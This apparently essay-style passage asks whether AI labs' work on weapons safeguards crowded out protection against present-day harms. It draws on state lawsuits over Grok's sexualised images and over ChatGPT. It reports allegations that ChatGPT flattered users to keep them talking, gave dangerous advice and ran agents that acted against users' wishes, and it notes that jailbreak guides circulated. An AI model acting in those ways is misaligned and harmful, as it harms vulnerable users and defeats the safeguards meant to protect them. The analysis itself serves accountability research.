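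Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and advertised a "spicy mode" to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. Grok's published instructions allegedly told it to assume good intent and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Virginia argues that when the company restricted image generation to paying users, it simply made the abuse profitable.

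The company replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it has sued users itself. No court has yet ruled on the states' accusations.

If Virginia's account is right, a focus on weapons did not cause the failure. The company decided to permit sexual content because it expected to gain from it, and Grok refused so little that early users often needed no jailbreak. Virginia also argues that most major developers had built their products so that people couldn't make such images. Several of those developers talk about weapons far more than Musk's company does. This single comparison is weak evidence against the displacement claim.

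Jailbreaks became more important once the company added limits. Virginia says users openly traded ways around them and that the company was slow to respond. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, while guides to getting past the restrictions circulated publicly. Better resistance to jailbreaks would have helped at that stage.

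In Europe, the main question is why existing law didn't work. A ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the European Union in early December 2026, but Vergnolle argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which already required large platforms to deal with systemic risks, should have helped prevent the scandal. She asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. Nothing in her account indicates that time spent on advanced AI delayed regulators, though it might have.

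### The state suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a harder case for defenders, because it has strict weapons safeguards and is accused of serious present harm. Eight states sued it on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the complaints, in which the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, while OpenAI told parents it was safe.

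The states blame rushed releases with too little testing, safeguards that are easy to get around, and models that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. None of these explanations involves weapons, but that is only weak evidence that weapons work didn't displace work on present-day harms. A consumer-protection suit has to show that the company misled people, and how the company divided its safety budget is largely irrelevant to that.

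In one allegation about resources, the states say OpenAI failed to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Its best-known such pledge, made in 2023, was for research on controlling AI smarter than people. If that is the pledge they mean, long-term safety research was short of resources too, which suggests that OpenAI prioritized new products over both kinds of safety work.

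The complaints also accuse OpenAI over AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes. The attorneys general evidently saw no need to choose between present harms and newer dangers. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Weapons safeguards may even help the people suing OpenAI. The company built special filters for biology while admitting it had no definitive evidence of danger, so it will have a harder time arguing that equally careful protection for suicidal teenagers was impractical.

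### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Defenders say that work on weapons filters also helps against other harms. Maple and colleagues' results partly support this. They applied the same jailbreak techniques to every hazard, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19% on average across the models. A defence that detects a technique, such as asking the model to play a fictional role, could therefore protect against many harms.

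A defence that works by recognising the subject is harder to apply to other harms. Anthropic's first filters could block questions about nerve agents because few ordinary users ask them. A scam email looks much like a real email from a bank, and a harassing message may be abusive only because it is the fiftieth that day. Filters built in the same way would probably work better on sexual images of children, which are wrong in any context, than on fraud. But when Anthropic launched its strictest filters in May 2025, they covered only CBRN weapons.

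A second reply is that budgets can grow. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments to support the idea that concern about one danger tends to accompany concern about others. The same may be true inside a company, if fear of weapons persuades managers to spend more on safety in general.

Percentages alone can't show whether weapons work displaced work on present-day harms. Suppose a company has 80 people working on fraud, harassment and sexual images, and 20 working on weapons. If it hires 60 more weapons specialists, the share working on present-day harms falls from 80% to 50%, although nobody has left that work. If it instead hires 40 and transfers 20 people from present-day harms to weapons, the share falls to 43%. Work on present-day harms is displaced only in the second case, but the two cases look much alike from outside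 the company.

Some resources are also hard to expand quickly. A company has a limited number of engineers who can build a good filter, and its leaders may have time to fix only one problem in the few days before a launch. Displacement is most plausible under these conditions, where it is also hardest for outsiders to observe.

People who defend weapons work on grounds of severity accept that it displaces some work on present-day harms. In 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that a big enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The principle is sound, because an engineered epidemic could kill more people than all scams and deepfakes combined.

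The argument from severity applies to the harm that safeguards can prevent, not to the whole danger. The more easily attackers can switch to an equally good open model, the less harm weapons filters prevent, and the weaker the case for spending the next million dollars on them rather than on help for suicidal users. Severity also can't excuse leaving out a safeguard that takes little effort, such as refusing to undress people in photographs, which would have taken very little away from work on pandemics.

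### The missing figures

Staffing and spending records could largely settle whether work on weapons safeguards displaced work on safeguards against present-day harms. The records would need to show how many people and how much computing each company assigned to each kind of harm, who moved between teams, and how long the company took to fix reported failures. They would be most useful if they covered the periods before and after Anthropic introduced its weapons safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced its own in July. No leading developer appears to have published these figures.

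Outsiders could run a rougher test by giving each new generation of closed models the same requests in every category of harm. If models became much harder to jailbreak on weapons but no harder on harassment or self-harm, it would be more plausible that weapons work had displaced work on those harms, although they might also be harder to filter. The MLCommons benchmark has suitable categories, but its first full results cover only eight open-weight models.

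Courts may get better evidence first. If the state suits go ahead, the attorneys general can demand internal documents about who worked on which safeguards and which staffing requests the companies turned down.
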